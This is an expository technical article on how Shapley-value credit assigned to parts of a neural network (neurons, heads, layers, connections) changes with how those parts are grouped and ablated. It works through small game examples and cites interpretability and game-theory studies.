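# How credit assigned to parts of a neural network depends on how the parts are defined

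## How Shapley values assign credit to the parts of a network

The Shapley value is a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work among the players who produced them. Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953, in *A value for n-person games*, as a way to evaluate the prospect of having to play a game. Researchers who apply the rule to neural networks treat the parts of a trained network as players and the network's performance as the proceeds, and they read each part's Shapley value as its share of the credit for that performance.

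The Shapley value of a part depends on how the network is divided into parts. Suppose a network has three units in two layers, with unit x in the first layer feeding units y and z in the second. The network works exactly when x and at least one of y and z are intact. If each unit is a separate part, x receives 2/3 of the credit and y and z receive 1/6 each, so the second layer receives 1/3 in total. If the second layer is treated as a single part, its credit rises to 1/2, even though the network is the same.

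The effect of a group can also differ from the summed effects of its members in much larger networks. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, disabled 50 groups of 100 neurons in a small reasoning model. In 90% of the groups, the effect of disabling the whole group had the opposite sign from the summed effects of disabling its neurons one by one. These are raw effects of removal, whereas Shapley values account for interactions between parts that one-at-a-time removal misses. But the three-unit network shows that Shapley values still vary with how finely the network is divided.

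### The game on a network

A cooperative game has a set N of n players and a function v that assigns a number v(S) to every coalition S, meaning every subset of N. In a network, the players are components that a researcher can disable, or ablate, individually, such as neurons, attention heads or layers. The number v(S) is then the network's performance with the components in S intact and all the other players ablated.

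The weights are not retrained for each S. Ghorbani and Zou (2020) give a practical reason in *Neuron Shapley*: even light retraining for each S would take far too much computation. So v(S) measures how well the trained network performs with parts missing, not how well a smaller network could have learned the task.

The theory also requires v(∅) = 0, where ∅ is the empty coalition. A network with every player ablated may still have a nonzero score, as when an image classifier guesses some labels correctly. Subtracting that score from every coalition's score meets the requirement. The credits then add up to the intact network's improvement over the fully ablated one.

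The simplest ablation sets a component's output to zero. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) also tries replacing the output with its average over a set of prompts, its value on a different prompt (resampling), or its value on a designated source prompt (patching). The choice of ablation can change v greatly. On questions about capital cities, zeroing 12 selected neurons in the language model Qwen3-0.6B cut the margin between the right and wrong answers by 27%, while giving them their values from other capital questions cut it by almost nothing. The neurons' values barely varied between questions, so zeroing removed a nearly constant signal that the output depended on, and resampling preserved it. Shapley values would therefore divide a sizeable effect among these 12 players under zeroing, but almost none under resampling.

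The credits also depend on the performance measure. Ghorbani and Zou computed credits for the filters of Inception-v3, an image classifier, first for accuracy and then for a score that rises as an adversary fools the network. The rank correlation between the two sets of credits was only 0.3.

Studies also differ widely in which parts they treat as players. Ghorbani and Zou divided Inception-v3 into 17,216 filters. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025), Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues used the 256 experts of Mixtral-8x7B, a language model that routes each piece of text through a few of these specialised sub-networks. *Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models* (2025) uses whole transformer layers, while *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) splits a single attention head into three players, its query, key and value channels, which together determine where the head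 reads from and what it copies.

### Credit as an average over orders

Suppose a researcher ablates every player and then restores them one at a time. The change in performance from restoring a player, which can be zero or negative, is that player's marginal contribution. This contribution depends on which players the researcher has already restored. The Shapley value removes this dependence by averaging each player's marginal contribution over all n! orders in which the n players could be restored.

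The units in the three-unit network can be added in six orders. In each order, performance rises from 0 to 1 exactly once, and the table shows which unit gets credit for the increase.

| Order of restoration | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, y, z | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x, z, y | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| y, x, z | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| y, z, x | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| z, x, y | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| z, y, x | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **2/3** | **1/6** | **1/6** |

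Unit x gets the credit whenever y or z has been restored before it. Unit y gets the credit only if x has been restored and z has not. Ablating one unit at a time would be less informative here. Removing either y or z alone does no harm because the other makes up for the loss, so both would score zero even though the network fails when both are removed.

Many orders share the same marginal contribution, since all that matters for player i is which players precede it. Collecting those orders gives the standard formula:

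φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], summed over all S that do not contain i.

Here |S| is the number of players in S. These players can return in |S|! orders before i, and the remaining players can return in (n − |S| − 1)! orders after i, so the weight is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the players in S return before i. For x, the coalitions {y} and {z} each have weight 1/6, and {y, z} has weight 1/3. Adding x to any of these three coalitions raises performance from 0 to 1, so the sum is again 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/3 = 2/3.

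Exact calculation quickly becomes impractical as the number of players grows. For a language model with 32 layers, *Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models* gives the number of evaluations as 32 × 2³². Storing and reusing each subset's score would still leave more than four billion. Scoring every subset is feasible only when there are few players. Yavuz did so for 12 neurons, measuring all 4,096 subsets while leaving the rest of the network intact. With more players, researchers average over a random sample of the orders. Ghorbani and Zou added two shortcuts, each of which reduced the computation roughly tenfold. They stopped following an order once performance had collapsed, and they took further samples only for filters whose place in the top 100 was still uncertain.

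The case for this particular average rests on four conditions.

- **Efficiency:** the credits of all players add up to v(N), the performance of the whole network.
- **Symmetry:** two players that have the same effect in every combination receive equal credit.
- **Null player:** a player whose presence never changes performance receives zero.
- **Additivity:** if performance is the sum of two measures, each player's credit is the sum of its credits under the two.

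Shapley proved that only one rule meets all four conditions. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) states the theorem but calls the last condition linearity, while *Circuit Fingerprints* uses "additivity" to mean efficiency. Ghorbani and Zou describe a practical use of additivity in the sense above. Several hospitals that are not allowed to share patient data can each compute credits for the same model on their own records, and the sum of those credits is the credit for the summed performance.

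All four conditions apply to a fixed list of players. Symmetry compares two players in the same game, and efficiency fixes the total credit in that game. None of the conditions relates the credits in one game to those in a coarser version of it, so both sets of numbers for the three-unit network are correct Shapley values. When the second layer counts as one player, x and the layer are equally necessary, so symmetry makes their credits equal and efficiency makes each 1/2. When y and z count separately, symmetry applies to y and z instead.

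### Dividends

A second route to the same credits starts by asking how much performance each combination of players adds beyond what its smaller combinations already supply. That amount is the combination's dividend, also known as the Harsanyi dividend. Kępczyński and Skibski (2025), in *Union Shapley Value*, define it by recursion. For a single player, d({i}) = v({i}). For a larger set,

d(S) = v(S) − Σ d(T), summed over all non-empty T that are smaller subsets of S.

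In the three-unit network, each unit scores 0 alone, so the single-unit dividends are all 0. The pair xy scores 1, so d(xy) = 1. Likewise, d(xz) = 1, but y and z together score 0, so d(yz) = 0. All three units together also score 1, but the dividends of the pairs already add up to 2, so d(xyz) = 1 − 2 = −1. This dividend is negative because y and z duplicate each other. Once x and y are intact, adding z gains nothing, so the −1 cancels the second success counted by the two pairs.

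By construction, v(S) is the sum of the dividends of all the non-empty sets inside S. That makes it easy to see who collects them. As players return in some order, the dividend d(T) arrives at the moment the last member of T is restored, and that member takes all of it. Over all orders each member of T is equally often the last, so on average each takes an equal share, d(T)/|T|. Adding up over every set to which a player belongs gives

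φᵢ = Σ d(T)/|T|, summed over all T that contain i.

For x this is 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3, and for y and z it is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. These are the averages in the table of orders. Efficiency follows because each d(T) is divided entirely among the members of T, and the dividends sum to v(N).

Performance can also take intermediate values, as in a game that Rozemberczki and colleagues work through. Players 1, 2 and 3 score 7, 11 and 14 alone. The pairs score 18 (players 1 and 2), 21 (1 and 3) and 23 (2 and 3), and all three together score 25. The first two pairs score exactly the sum of their members, so their dividends are zero. Players 2 and 3 together score 2 less than their sum, so their dividend is −2. The dividends of all the smaller sets add up to 30, so the full set has a dividend of 25 − 30 = −5. Player 1 receives its solo score plus a third of that dividend, 7 − 5/3 = 16/3, which is the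 figure Rozemberczki and colleagues get by averaging over the six orders. Its credit is below its solo score only because of the overlap among all three players.

Grouping parts can change their credit because |T| in the formula counts players, and merging y and z into one player changes how many players share some of the dividends.

### From lesion studies to artificial networks

The method came to networks from neuroscience, where researchers have long inferred what a brain region does from the deficits that follow its damage. *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis* (Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues, 2003) argued that damaging one element at a time is inadequate even for simple neuronal systems. *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* (Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues, 2004) introduced multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis, which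 computes Shapley values from the results of damaging many combinations of elements. The paper tested it on a neurophysiological model and on data from reversible deactivation experiments. A follow-up, *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value*, concerned the neural controllers of evolved artificial agents.

*Neuron Shapley* applied the idea to image classifiers of practical size. Ablating the 10 filters with the highest credit lowered Inception-v3's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and ablating the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Ablating 20 random filters made no difference. Dixit and colleagues have since applied the multi-perturbation method itself to modern architectures.

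A smaller experiment shows that the effect of an ablation can depend on whether the part removed is a neuron or a connection. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) evolved a compact network to play the arcade game Space Invaders, then ablated its neurons and connections. Of all the single ablations, cutting the connection from neuron 0 to itself did the most damage, but ablating neuron 0 with all 11 of its connections, including that one, did no harm.

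The wiring explains the discrepancy. Neuron 0, the output for "no action", is excited by an input from neuron −4 and inhibited by its self-connection. Removing only the self-connection makes neuron 0 overactive, so the agent mostly sits still, but if the input is removed too, neuron 0 stays quiet and the agent plays normally. Shapley values estimated from 1,000 sampled orders were large and positive for the self-connection and negative for the input from neuron −4, although cutting that input alone had made little difference.

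An idealised game with just these two connections as players reproduces the signs of their credits. Performance is measured relative to the state in which both are cut, and a frozen agent scores −1. The self-connection alone scores 0, the input alone scores −1, and the two together score 0. The input's own dividend is therefore −1 and the pair's is +1, which the two connections split equally. The input receives −1 + 1/2 = −1/2 and the self-connection receives +1/2. These credits sum to zero, which is consistent with the fact that removing the whole neuron does no harm.

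## What has to stay fixed when a network is divided differently

Merging y and z in the three-unit network raised their credit from 1/3 to 1/2. Nothing else about the game changed, so the new division caused the increase. In experiments on real networks, researchers who change the list of players often change the ablation too, so the credits at the two grains come from different games.

### The quotient game

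A partition P of the player set N divides N into non-overlapping groups that together contain every player. One partition refines another if each of its groups lies inside a single group of the other. For example, the partition of a network into neurons refines its partition into layers.

Treating each group as one player means that its members are either all intact or all ablated. The resulting game is the quotient game,

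v_P(K) = v(union of the groups in K),

where K is any set of groups. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, apply this definition to the input features of a model, and contrast a group's credit as one player with the sum of its members' credits.

Every score in the quotient game comes from the original game. With the second layer merged, the three-unit network has four coalitions: the empty one, {x}, {y, z} and {x, y, z}. They score 0, 0, 0 and 1, as before. The other four coalitions of the original game are excluded because they contain only one of y and z. In general, m groups have 2^m coalitions, all among the original 2ⁿ. A researcher who has stored every v(S) can therefore compute the credits for any coarser partition without running the network again. Merging units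 into small groups and then merging those into larger ones gives the same game as merging directly into the larger groups.

Researchers often run a new experiment at the coarser grain, ablating whole groups by whatever method suits groups. Let w(K) be the performance they measure with only the groups in K intact. The two grains share one game only if w(K) = v_P(K) for every K, which means that ablating a group must have the same effect as ablating all its members together, whatever else is ablated. Otherwise, a discrepancy between a group's credit and its members' credits may come from the ablation method rather than the grouping.

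### Ablating a group and ablating its members

In a transformer layer, attention heads first collect information from other positions in the text and add their outputs to a running total, the residual stream. An MLP block, which is a bank of neurons, then takes that total as input and adds its own output. Zeroing every head in a layer leaves the MLP running, whereas skipping the layer removes the MLP too. The members of a layer are therefore its heads and its MLP.

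*Shapley Head Pruning* (2022) treats only attention heads as players. It multiplies each head's output by a gate of 0 or 1 and measures scores relative to a baseline with all heads removed. The MLPs still work in that baseline. If the players are whole layers, the baseline lacks the MLPs too, so the two analyses divide different totals. The choice of parts also affects pruning. On a sentiment task, *Pruning Redundant Mappings in Transformer Models via Spectral-Normalized Identity Prior* (2020) found that pruning attention and MLP stages separately preserved accuracy much better than pruning whole layers.

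Even when a list of a component's parts is complete, removing all of them can have a different effect from removing the component. In many models, an MLP block outputs a weighted sum of its neurons' activations plus a constant, the bias. Zeroing all the neurons leaves the bias in place, but zeroing the block's output removes it. BERT, an older language model, rescales the running total after each addition. Zeroing every part of a BERT layer is therefore different from skipping the layer, because the layer still rescales what passes through it.

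Replacing activations with their averages solves the bias problem, because the block's average output is the weighted sum of its neurons' average activations plus the bias. More generally, if a researcher fixes one replacement value for each component in advance, ablating several components gives the same result however the researcher groups them. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives the equivalent rule for input features as F(x_S) = f(x_S, r), where x_S holds the values of the retained features and r holds the fixed values of the rest.

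Replacing signals with their averages gives inconsistent results when the researcher ablates the group at its output but the members at an earlier point. Suppose a component multiplies two signals, both equal to 1 on half of the inputs and 3 on the other half. Its average output is (1 + 9)/2 = 5, but if each signal is fixed at its average of 2, the output is 4. An attention head also multiplies signals, since its queries and keys determine the weights on its values. Fixing the queries, keys and values at their averages therefore differs from fixing the head's output at its average.

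*Circuit Fingerprints* avoids this problem by taking the replacements from one corrupted prompt. When all three channels are switched to that prompt, the head outputs exactly what it would output on that prompt. The channels' credits add up to the difference between the head's score with all channels clean and with all channels corrupted. That total is the head's own score, not the Shapley value it would receive in a game with other heads.

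A component's replacement value may also depend on which other components are ablated. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) replaces a component with the constant that does the least damage to the model's predictions. Li and Janson tested this on GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median component, the resulting loss was 11% of the loss from zeroing and 33% of the loss from using the average. But the best constants change with the set of ablated components. Constants fitted to single heads and constants fitted jointly to a layer therefore define different games, unless the researcher refits them for every combination of heads and every combination of layers. Li and Janson call refitting for every candidate circuit intractable.

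### Joint and independent replacement

When resampling several components, a researcher can take all the replacement values from one other input (joint replacement) or choose an input separately for each component (independent replacement). Methods that credit input features differ in the same way. Covert and colleagues note that KernelSHAP draws the missing features jointly, whereas Quantitative Input Influence draws each one separately.

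In a simple example, two neurons, a and b, always carry the same binary signal, which takes each value on half of the inputs. A later unit gives the right answer whenever the two agree. The table shows the later unit's accuracy under each kind of replacement.

| Intact neurons | Joint replacement | Independent replacement |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 1 | 1 |
| a only | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| b only | 1/2 | 1/2 |
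| neither | 1 | 1/2 |

Under joint replacement, the two neurons still agree when both are ablated, so there is no performance to divide and each neuron receives 0. Under independent replacement, the total to divide is 1/2 and each neuron receives 1/4. In this example, the pair's credit equals the sum of the two neurons' credits as long as the researcher uses the same kind of replacement for the pair as for the individual neurons.

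Drawing one replacement input per player gives a different result. If a and b are separate players, their replacement values come from independent draws and their credits add up to 1/2, but if the pair is one player, both values come from the same draw and the credit is 0. This rule therefore changes the game whenever the list of players changes. To keep the game fixed, the way replacement values are chosen must depend only on which components are missing, not on how they are grouped.

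Published methods differ in how many replacement inputs they allow. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), which introduced the circuit-finding algorithm ACDC, takes the values for all the parts that do not matter from the same second input. Causal scrubbing, a method for testing explanations of a circuit, allows any number of replacement inputs, according to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024).

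*The Hydra Effect* (2023) favours resampling because every replacement is a naturally occurring set of activations. For a group, this is guaranteed only if all the members' values come from the same input. Drawing each value independently can produce combinations that never occurred in training, and Li and Janson warn that such conflicting signals can degrade performance beyond the effect of losing information. But replacing the values jointly, from the same input, gives a and b no credit even though the later unit relies on both. A researcher can compare grains with either method, provided they use the same one throughout.

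### Nested, crossing and mixed divisions

Partitions are easiest to compare when they nest, as when neurons are grouped into MLP blocks and MLP blocks into layers. Miroshnikov and colleagues represent a series of nested partitions as a tree whose leaves are the individual features. Each coarser level defines a quotient game, in which the players are groups of the players at the next finer level.

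Other partitions cut across each other. Suppose four neurons form two layers, {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and two functional modules, {1, 3} and {2, 4}. Both partitions give quotients of the same neuron game, but they share only two coalitions, the empty one and the whole network. Measuring every combination of layers therefore gives no score for either module alone. To relate the two sets of credits, a researcher needs a partition that refines both. The coarsest such partition has one group for each overlap between a layer and a module, so here each group is a single neuron.

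Many studies mix parts of different sizes in one list. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) tests attribution methods on lists that combine attention heads with either whole MLP blocks or single MLP neurons. In GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each, the list with whole MLPs would have 156 players. Splitting each MLP into its 3,072 neurons would raise the number to 37,008.

A mixed list is a valid partition, so its quotient game is well defined. But under the symmetry condition, a single head and a block of 3,072 neurons each count as one player, so ranking them compares parts of very different sizes. Splitting the MLPs can also change the heads' credits even though the heads stay the same, just as splitting the second layer of the three-unit network raised x's credit from 1/2 to 2/3. Two mixed lists can cross, meaning that neither refines the other. For example, a list of single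 heads and whole MLPs crosses a list of whole attention stages and single neurons, though both are coarser than the list of all heads and neurons.

### Nodes and links

Fakhar and Hilgetag's Space Invaders network is an example of two divisions that use different kinds of part. The network has 19 neurons and 51 working connections. It scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random play. It scored 175 when noise replaced the game image and 129 when its connection weights were shuffled, so its performance depended on both the game image and the arrangement of the weights.

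Fakhar and Hilgetag ablated every neuron and every connection one at a time, with 512 trials of 16 games for each. They then estimated Shapley values for the neurons and, separately, for the connections, using about 70,000 distinct combinations of lesions in all.

| Players | Most damaging single ablations | Highest Shapley value | Notable negative Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | −1 and −9 | 0 | −4 |
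| Connections | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | −4 → 0 |

Single ablations singled out different parts of the network in the two divisions. The Shapley values matched better. Neuron 0 and its self-connection both ranked at the top, and neuron −4 and its connection to neuron 0 both had negative values. Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that the credits of the two neurons can be traced to these two connections.

However, the neuron game is not a quotient of the connection game, because the neurons' sets of connections overlap and so do not form a partition. Fakhar and Hilgetag ablate a neuron by cutting all its incoming and outgoing connections, so a connection between two neurons belongs to both and works only if both are intact. If each connection contributed a fixed amount regardless of the others, the Shapley value would split that amount equally between its two neurons, because each is equally likely to be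 restored second.

In the idealised game with only the connections 0 → 0 and −4 → 0, the connections received credits of +1/2 and −1/2 when they were the players. If neurons 0 and −4 are the players instead, both receive 0, because the agent never freezes and every coalition scores 0. Freezing requires the input from neuron −4 without the self-connection, and removing neuron 0 removes both. In the full network, too, no combination of neuron lesions can remove the self-connection but keep that input. The match between neurons and connections in the full network must therefore depend on other interactions as well, perhaps on the competition between neuron 0 and neuron 4, another output neuron.

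Assigning each connection only to the neuron that sends it would give a true partition. Ablating a neuron would then mean cutting its outgoing connections. In the idealised game, neuron 0 would receive a credit of +1/2 and neuron −4 a credit of −1/2.

The same approach works in language models with a residual stream, where each later part reads a sum of earlier outputs. To ablate the link from layer i to layer j, *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) subtracts i's output from j's input and adds the output i produces on a corrupted prompt. Doing this for every link out of i, including the one to the final output, is equivalent to replacing i's output everywhere, as long as every link uses the same corrupted prompt. Li and Janson similarly keep the values consistent by fitting one constant per component and sending it along all of that component's ablated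 links.

### Parts in series and parts in parallel

Components in the same layer of a feedforward network work in parallel, so ablating one does not change the outputs of the others, but when components are in series, ablating an earlier one changes the input to the later ones. This difference matters for credit, as a result about attention flow shows.

Attention flow (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) treats a transformer's attention weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the largest total flow they can carry. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021) takes the positions in one layer as players and defines v(S) as the flow that passes through the players in S. The paper computes the flow once, for the whole network, so blocking a player removes that player's outflow and leaves the others' unchanged. A player's marginal contribution is the same whatever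 order the players are added in and equals its outflow, which is therefore its Shapley value.

The argument fails for players in different layers. If one unit of flow passes through player a and then through player b, each has an outflow of 1. The outflows add up to 2, but the total flow is 1, which violates efficiency. In a game that requires both players, each would receive 1/2.

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, found that even in the one-layer result, the largest flow may not be unique. If one unit of flow can pass through either of two parallel players, all of it may go through one, all through the other, or some through each. The total is the same, but the outflows differ, so they do not define a single set of credits. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht add a penalty that selects a unique flow and prove that its outflows are Shapley values, again only for players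 in the same layer.

The corrected result still depends on how v is defined. Because v(S) is a sum of fixed outflows, merging players in the same layer gives the group the sum of its members' credits. In ablation experiments, the group's credit may differ from that sum. In the three-unit network, y and z work in parallel and ablating one does not change the other's output, but merging them changes their combined credit because either one is enough for the network to work. Attention flow could also reroute through the remaining player if it were recomputed after each blockage.

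For parts in series, a researcher also has to decide whether an "intact" component can respond to earlier ablations or is held at its usual output. *Successor Heads* (2023), a study of attention heads that map an item such as Monday to the next in its sequence, separates a head's direct effect on the output from its indirect effect through later components. This mapping accounted for 33% of the head's helpful effect when measured directly, 5.8% when measured indirectly and 30% when measured in total. Measuring direct effects for heads and total effects for layers would therefore change the kind of effect being measured as well as the parts.

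Later components can respond strongly when earlier ones are ablated. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) examined nine later neurons in Mistral-7B that normally opposed the model's verdict. Although these nine were not ablated themselves, ablating two earlier neurons together changed the sign of eight of their contributions, so that those eight supported the verdict. Ablating only the more influential of the two earlier neurons had this effect on four.

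Whole layers are also in series, so removing many of them leaves the rest with inputs unlike those they normally receive. *Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models* argues that coalitions with too few active layers, or with active layers too far apart, distort the Shapley value. It therefore computes each layer's credit only from combinations of layers within a sliding window around it. This may measure each layer more realistically, but the credits of different layers then come from different games, so there is no single v from which to form the quotient game for a block of layers.

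## Why a group's credit differs from the sum of its members' credits

If the ablation method and the performance measure stay the same, merging components doesn't change the dividends, only how the Shapley value divides them. The merged credit of a group A is the Shapley value it receives as one player, its member sum is the total its members receive as separate players, and its gap is the merged credit minus the member sum. The second layer of the three-unit network has a merged credit of 1/2, a member sum of 1/3 and a gap of 1/6.

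### The formula for the gap

The Shapley value shares each dividend d(T) equally among the players needed to complete T. In the quotient game, these players are the groups that T touches, meaning the groups with at least one member in T. If T touches g(T) groups, each receives d(T)/g(T), no matter how many of its members belong to T:

merged credit of A = Σ d(T)/g(T), summed over all T that touch A.

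When the components are separate players, each member of T receives d(T)/|T|, and |T∩A| of those members belong to A:

member sum of A = Σ d(T) · |T∩A|/|T|, summed over the same T.

Merging therefore replaces a division by number of components with a division by number of groups, and the gap is the difference:

gap of A = Σ d(T) · [ 1/g(T) − |T∩A|/|T| ].

The formula is simpler when A is the only merged group and everything outside it remains a separate player. Suppose T has k members in A and m outside. It then touches m + 1 groups, so A receives d(T)/(m + 1), the weight that Marichal, Kojadinovic and Fujimoto, in *Axiomatic characterizations of generalized values*, derive for a coalition that acts as a unit. As separate players, A's members would have received k/(k + m) of the dividend. Subtracting gives

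gap of A = −Σ d(T) · m(k − 1) / [(m + 1)(k + m)].

A term is zero if k = 1, because merging A then leaves the number of players sharing d(T) unchanged. It is also zero if m = 0, because A receives the whole dividend whether or not its members are merged. Only interactions between at least two members of A and at least one outsider affect the gap. A positive dividend from such an interaction lowers the merged credit relative to the sum of the members' credits, and a negative one raises it.

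The fraction multiplying d(T) is always less than 1. It is 1/6 when T contains two members and one outsider, and about 0.82 when T contains 100 members and 10 outsiders. In a three-player game, only the full set contains both members of a merged pair and an outsider, so the gap of any pair is −d(N)/6. The three-unit network has d(xyz) = −1, so the layer's gap is 1/6.

Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2023), in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, study a similar discrepancy for input variables such as words. They call it a conflict of attributions and trace it to interactions that contain some members of a group but not all. However, they define group credit differently. They count only interactions that contain the entire group, and give the group a share of each equal to the number of variables in the group divided by the number in the interaction.

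The conflict they describe differs from the gap between a group's merged credit and the sum of its members' credits. If a network needs all three of its heads, their rule gives a pair of heads 2/3. This equals the sum of the two heads' credits, so there is no conflict in their sense, but the pair's merged credit is 1/2. For the second layer of the three-unit network, with dividends as the interactions, their rule gives −2/3.

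### Three games on three heads

A network with three attention heads, a, b and c, either works (score 1) or fails (score 0). In one version the network needs all three heads, in another any one is enough, and in a third any two are enough. The heads are interchangeable in each version, so each receives 1/3 of the credit. The table shows how the credit changes when a and b are merged into one part.

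| Heads required | Dividend of one head | Dividend of a pair | Dividend of all three | Member sum of a and b | Merged credit of a and b | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 | −1/6 |
| Any one | 1 | −1 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 | −1/6 |
| Any two | 0 | 1 | −2 | 2/3 | 1 | +1/3 |

After the merge, a network that needs all three heads needs both the pair and c, so they share the credit equally. They also share it equally if any one head is enough, because the pair and c can each succeed alone. If any two heads are enough, c fails alone and adds nothing to the pair, so c is a null player and the pair gets all the credit.

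The individual credits are identical in the three versions, but the merged credits differ. Exact credits for single heads are therefore not enough to determine the credit of a group of heads. Finding the group's credit requires either the dividends or new measurements of the group.

The results also rule out a simple link between redundancy and the gap. A network that works with any one of its three heads is as redundant as a three-head network can be, and one that needs all three has no redundancy, but both have the same gap.

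Marichal and colleagues define the dual of a game as v*(S) = v(N) − v(N∖S), the performance lost by ablating S. When any one of the three heads is enough, performance is lost only if all three are ablated, so the dual is the game that needs all three. Restoring players in one order and ablating them in the reverse order produces the same changes in performance, attributed to the same players. A game and its dual therefore have the same Shapley values at every grain.

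### How outsiders change an interaction

For a merged pair, the sign of the gap has a more intuitive explanation. Let S be the set of outsiders that are intact. The interaction of i and j in the presence of S is

δ(S) = v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S).

It is positive if the two components complement each other and negative if they duplicate each other.

Suppose each player returns at a random time between 0 and 1, which makes all orders equally likely. If i returns at time t, then j is already back with probability t, and in that case i's contribution includes the interaction δ(S). The same holds for j. As separate players, the two therefore collect the interaction 2t times on average. If they return at time t as a merged pair, they collect it exactly once. Their other contributions are the same in both cases, so

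gap of {i, j} = average of (1 − 2t) · δ(S), taken over the time t and the outsiders S that are back by then.

The interaction between i and j adds to the gap when few outsiders have been restored and subtracts from it when most have. If the outsiders do not affect the interaction, these contributions cancel and the gap is zero, however strongly i and j complement or duplicate each other.

Segal (2003), in *Collusion, Exclusion, and Inclusion in Random-Order Bargaining*, derived the corresponding condition for players who combine their resources before bargaining. In the version that Flores, Molina and Tejada (2018), in *Evaluating groups with the generalized Shapley value*, give, merging two players does not lower their joint credit if every outsider reduces their complementarity (or leaves it unchanged) in every coalition. If every outsider increases it, merging does not raise their credit.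 The three-head games meet these conditions:

| Heads required | Interaction of a and b, c ablated | Interaction of a and b, c intact | Change due to c | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0 | +1 | +1 | −1/6 |
| Any one | −1 | 0 | +1 | −1/6 |
| Any two | +1 | −1 | −2 | +1/3 |

Restoring a third component can either remove the redundancy between two others or create it. When any one head is enough, a and b duplicate each other only while c is missing. Restoring c makes both unnecessary, so their interaction rises from −1 to 0. In the three-unit network, y and z do nothing while x is ablated and duplicate each other once x is intact. Their interaction falls from 0 to −1, which gives a positive gap.

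### A bottleneck and a layer of n units

The three-unit network belongs to a family in which a single bottleneck unit x feeds a layer of n units. Suppose the network works when x and at least r of the n units are intact. If the layer is treated as one player, the network needs both players, so each receives 1/2 of the credit for any n and r.

If the units are separate players, x gets the credit in every order in which at least r units return before it. The number of units that return before x is equally likely to be any of 0, 1, ..., n, so x gets the credit in (n + 1 − r)/(n + 1) of the orders. The layer's member sum is the remaining r/(n + 1), which is 1/(n + 1) if one unit is enough and n/(n + 1) if the network needs all n.

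For a layer of nine units, the credits are as follows.

| Units required | Credit of x | Credit of each layer unit | Member sum of the layer | Merged credit of the layer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9/10 | 1/90 | 1/10 | 1/2 | +2/5 |
| 5 | 1/2 | 1/18 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 9 | 1/10 | 1/10 | 9/10 | 1/2 | −2/5 |

When the units are treated separately, the bottleneck has nine times the layer's total credit in the first row and one ninth of it in the last. Merging the layer always makes the two equal. As n grows, the gaps in the first and last rows approach +1/2 and −1/2, so the discrepancy is largest in wide layers.

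The middle row has no gap even though the units and the bottleneck interact strongly. For example, the set of x and any five units has a dividend of 1, which on its own would lower the merged credit, but the negative dividends of larger sets cancel this effect exactly. A measured gap of zero is therefore not evidence that a group doesn't interact with the rest of the network.

Flores and colleagues note that when a network needs all n of its components, merging c of them into one gives the group a credit of 1/(n − c + 1). The separate credits of those c components add up to c/n. For example, if a network needs all 12 of its heads, merging six of them reduces their total credit from 1/2 to 1/7. Game theorists call this kind of loss Harsanyi's paradox.

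### Regrouping the outsiders

If we also merge the other six heads in that network into one group, the credit of the first six returns to 1/2. The first group has not changed, but it now shares the credit with one other player instead of six.

A single component's credit can also change when other components are merged. In the three-head network that needs every head, a receives 1/3 when all the heads are separate and 1/2 when b and c are merged. The formula for a group merged on its own gives a single component no gap, because k = 1. The general formula allows a gap, because merging other components reduces g(T), the number of groups that share the dividend.

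Efficiency requires the credits to add up to v(N) at every grain, so the gaps of all the groups in a partition add up to zero. When b and c merge, their joint credit falls by 1/6, and a's credit rises by the same amount.

Regrouping some components can also reverse the ranking of two others. Suppose head a works only together with units c and d, and the three of them add 1 to the score. Head b adds 0.4 by itself. With four separate players, a receives 1/3 and ranks below b. If c and d are merged, a receives 1/2 and ranks above b. A ranking of two heads is therefore incomplete without a description of how the rest of the network is divided.

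McQuillin and Sugden (2018), in *Balanced externalities and the Shapley value*, found a symmetry in these side effects. One example is the glove game, in which one player has a right-hand glove, two others each have a left-hand glove, and only a matching pair has value. This is the three-unit network with x holding the right-hand glove. Merging y and z lowers x's credit by 1/6, from 2/3 to 1/2, and merging x and z lowers y's credit by the same amount, from 1/6 to 0.

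McQuillin and Sugden prove that the effect on player i of merging j with k always equals the effect on j of merging i with k. Dividends show why. Merging j with k matters to i only through sets T that contain all three, because those sets lose one of the players that share their dividend. Player i's credit therefore changes by

Σ d(T) / [ |T|(|T| − 1) ], summed over all T that contain i, j and k.

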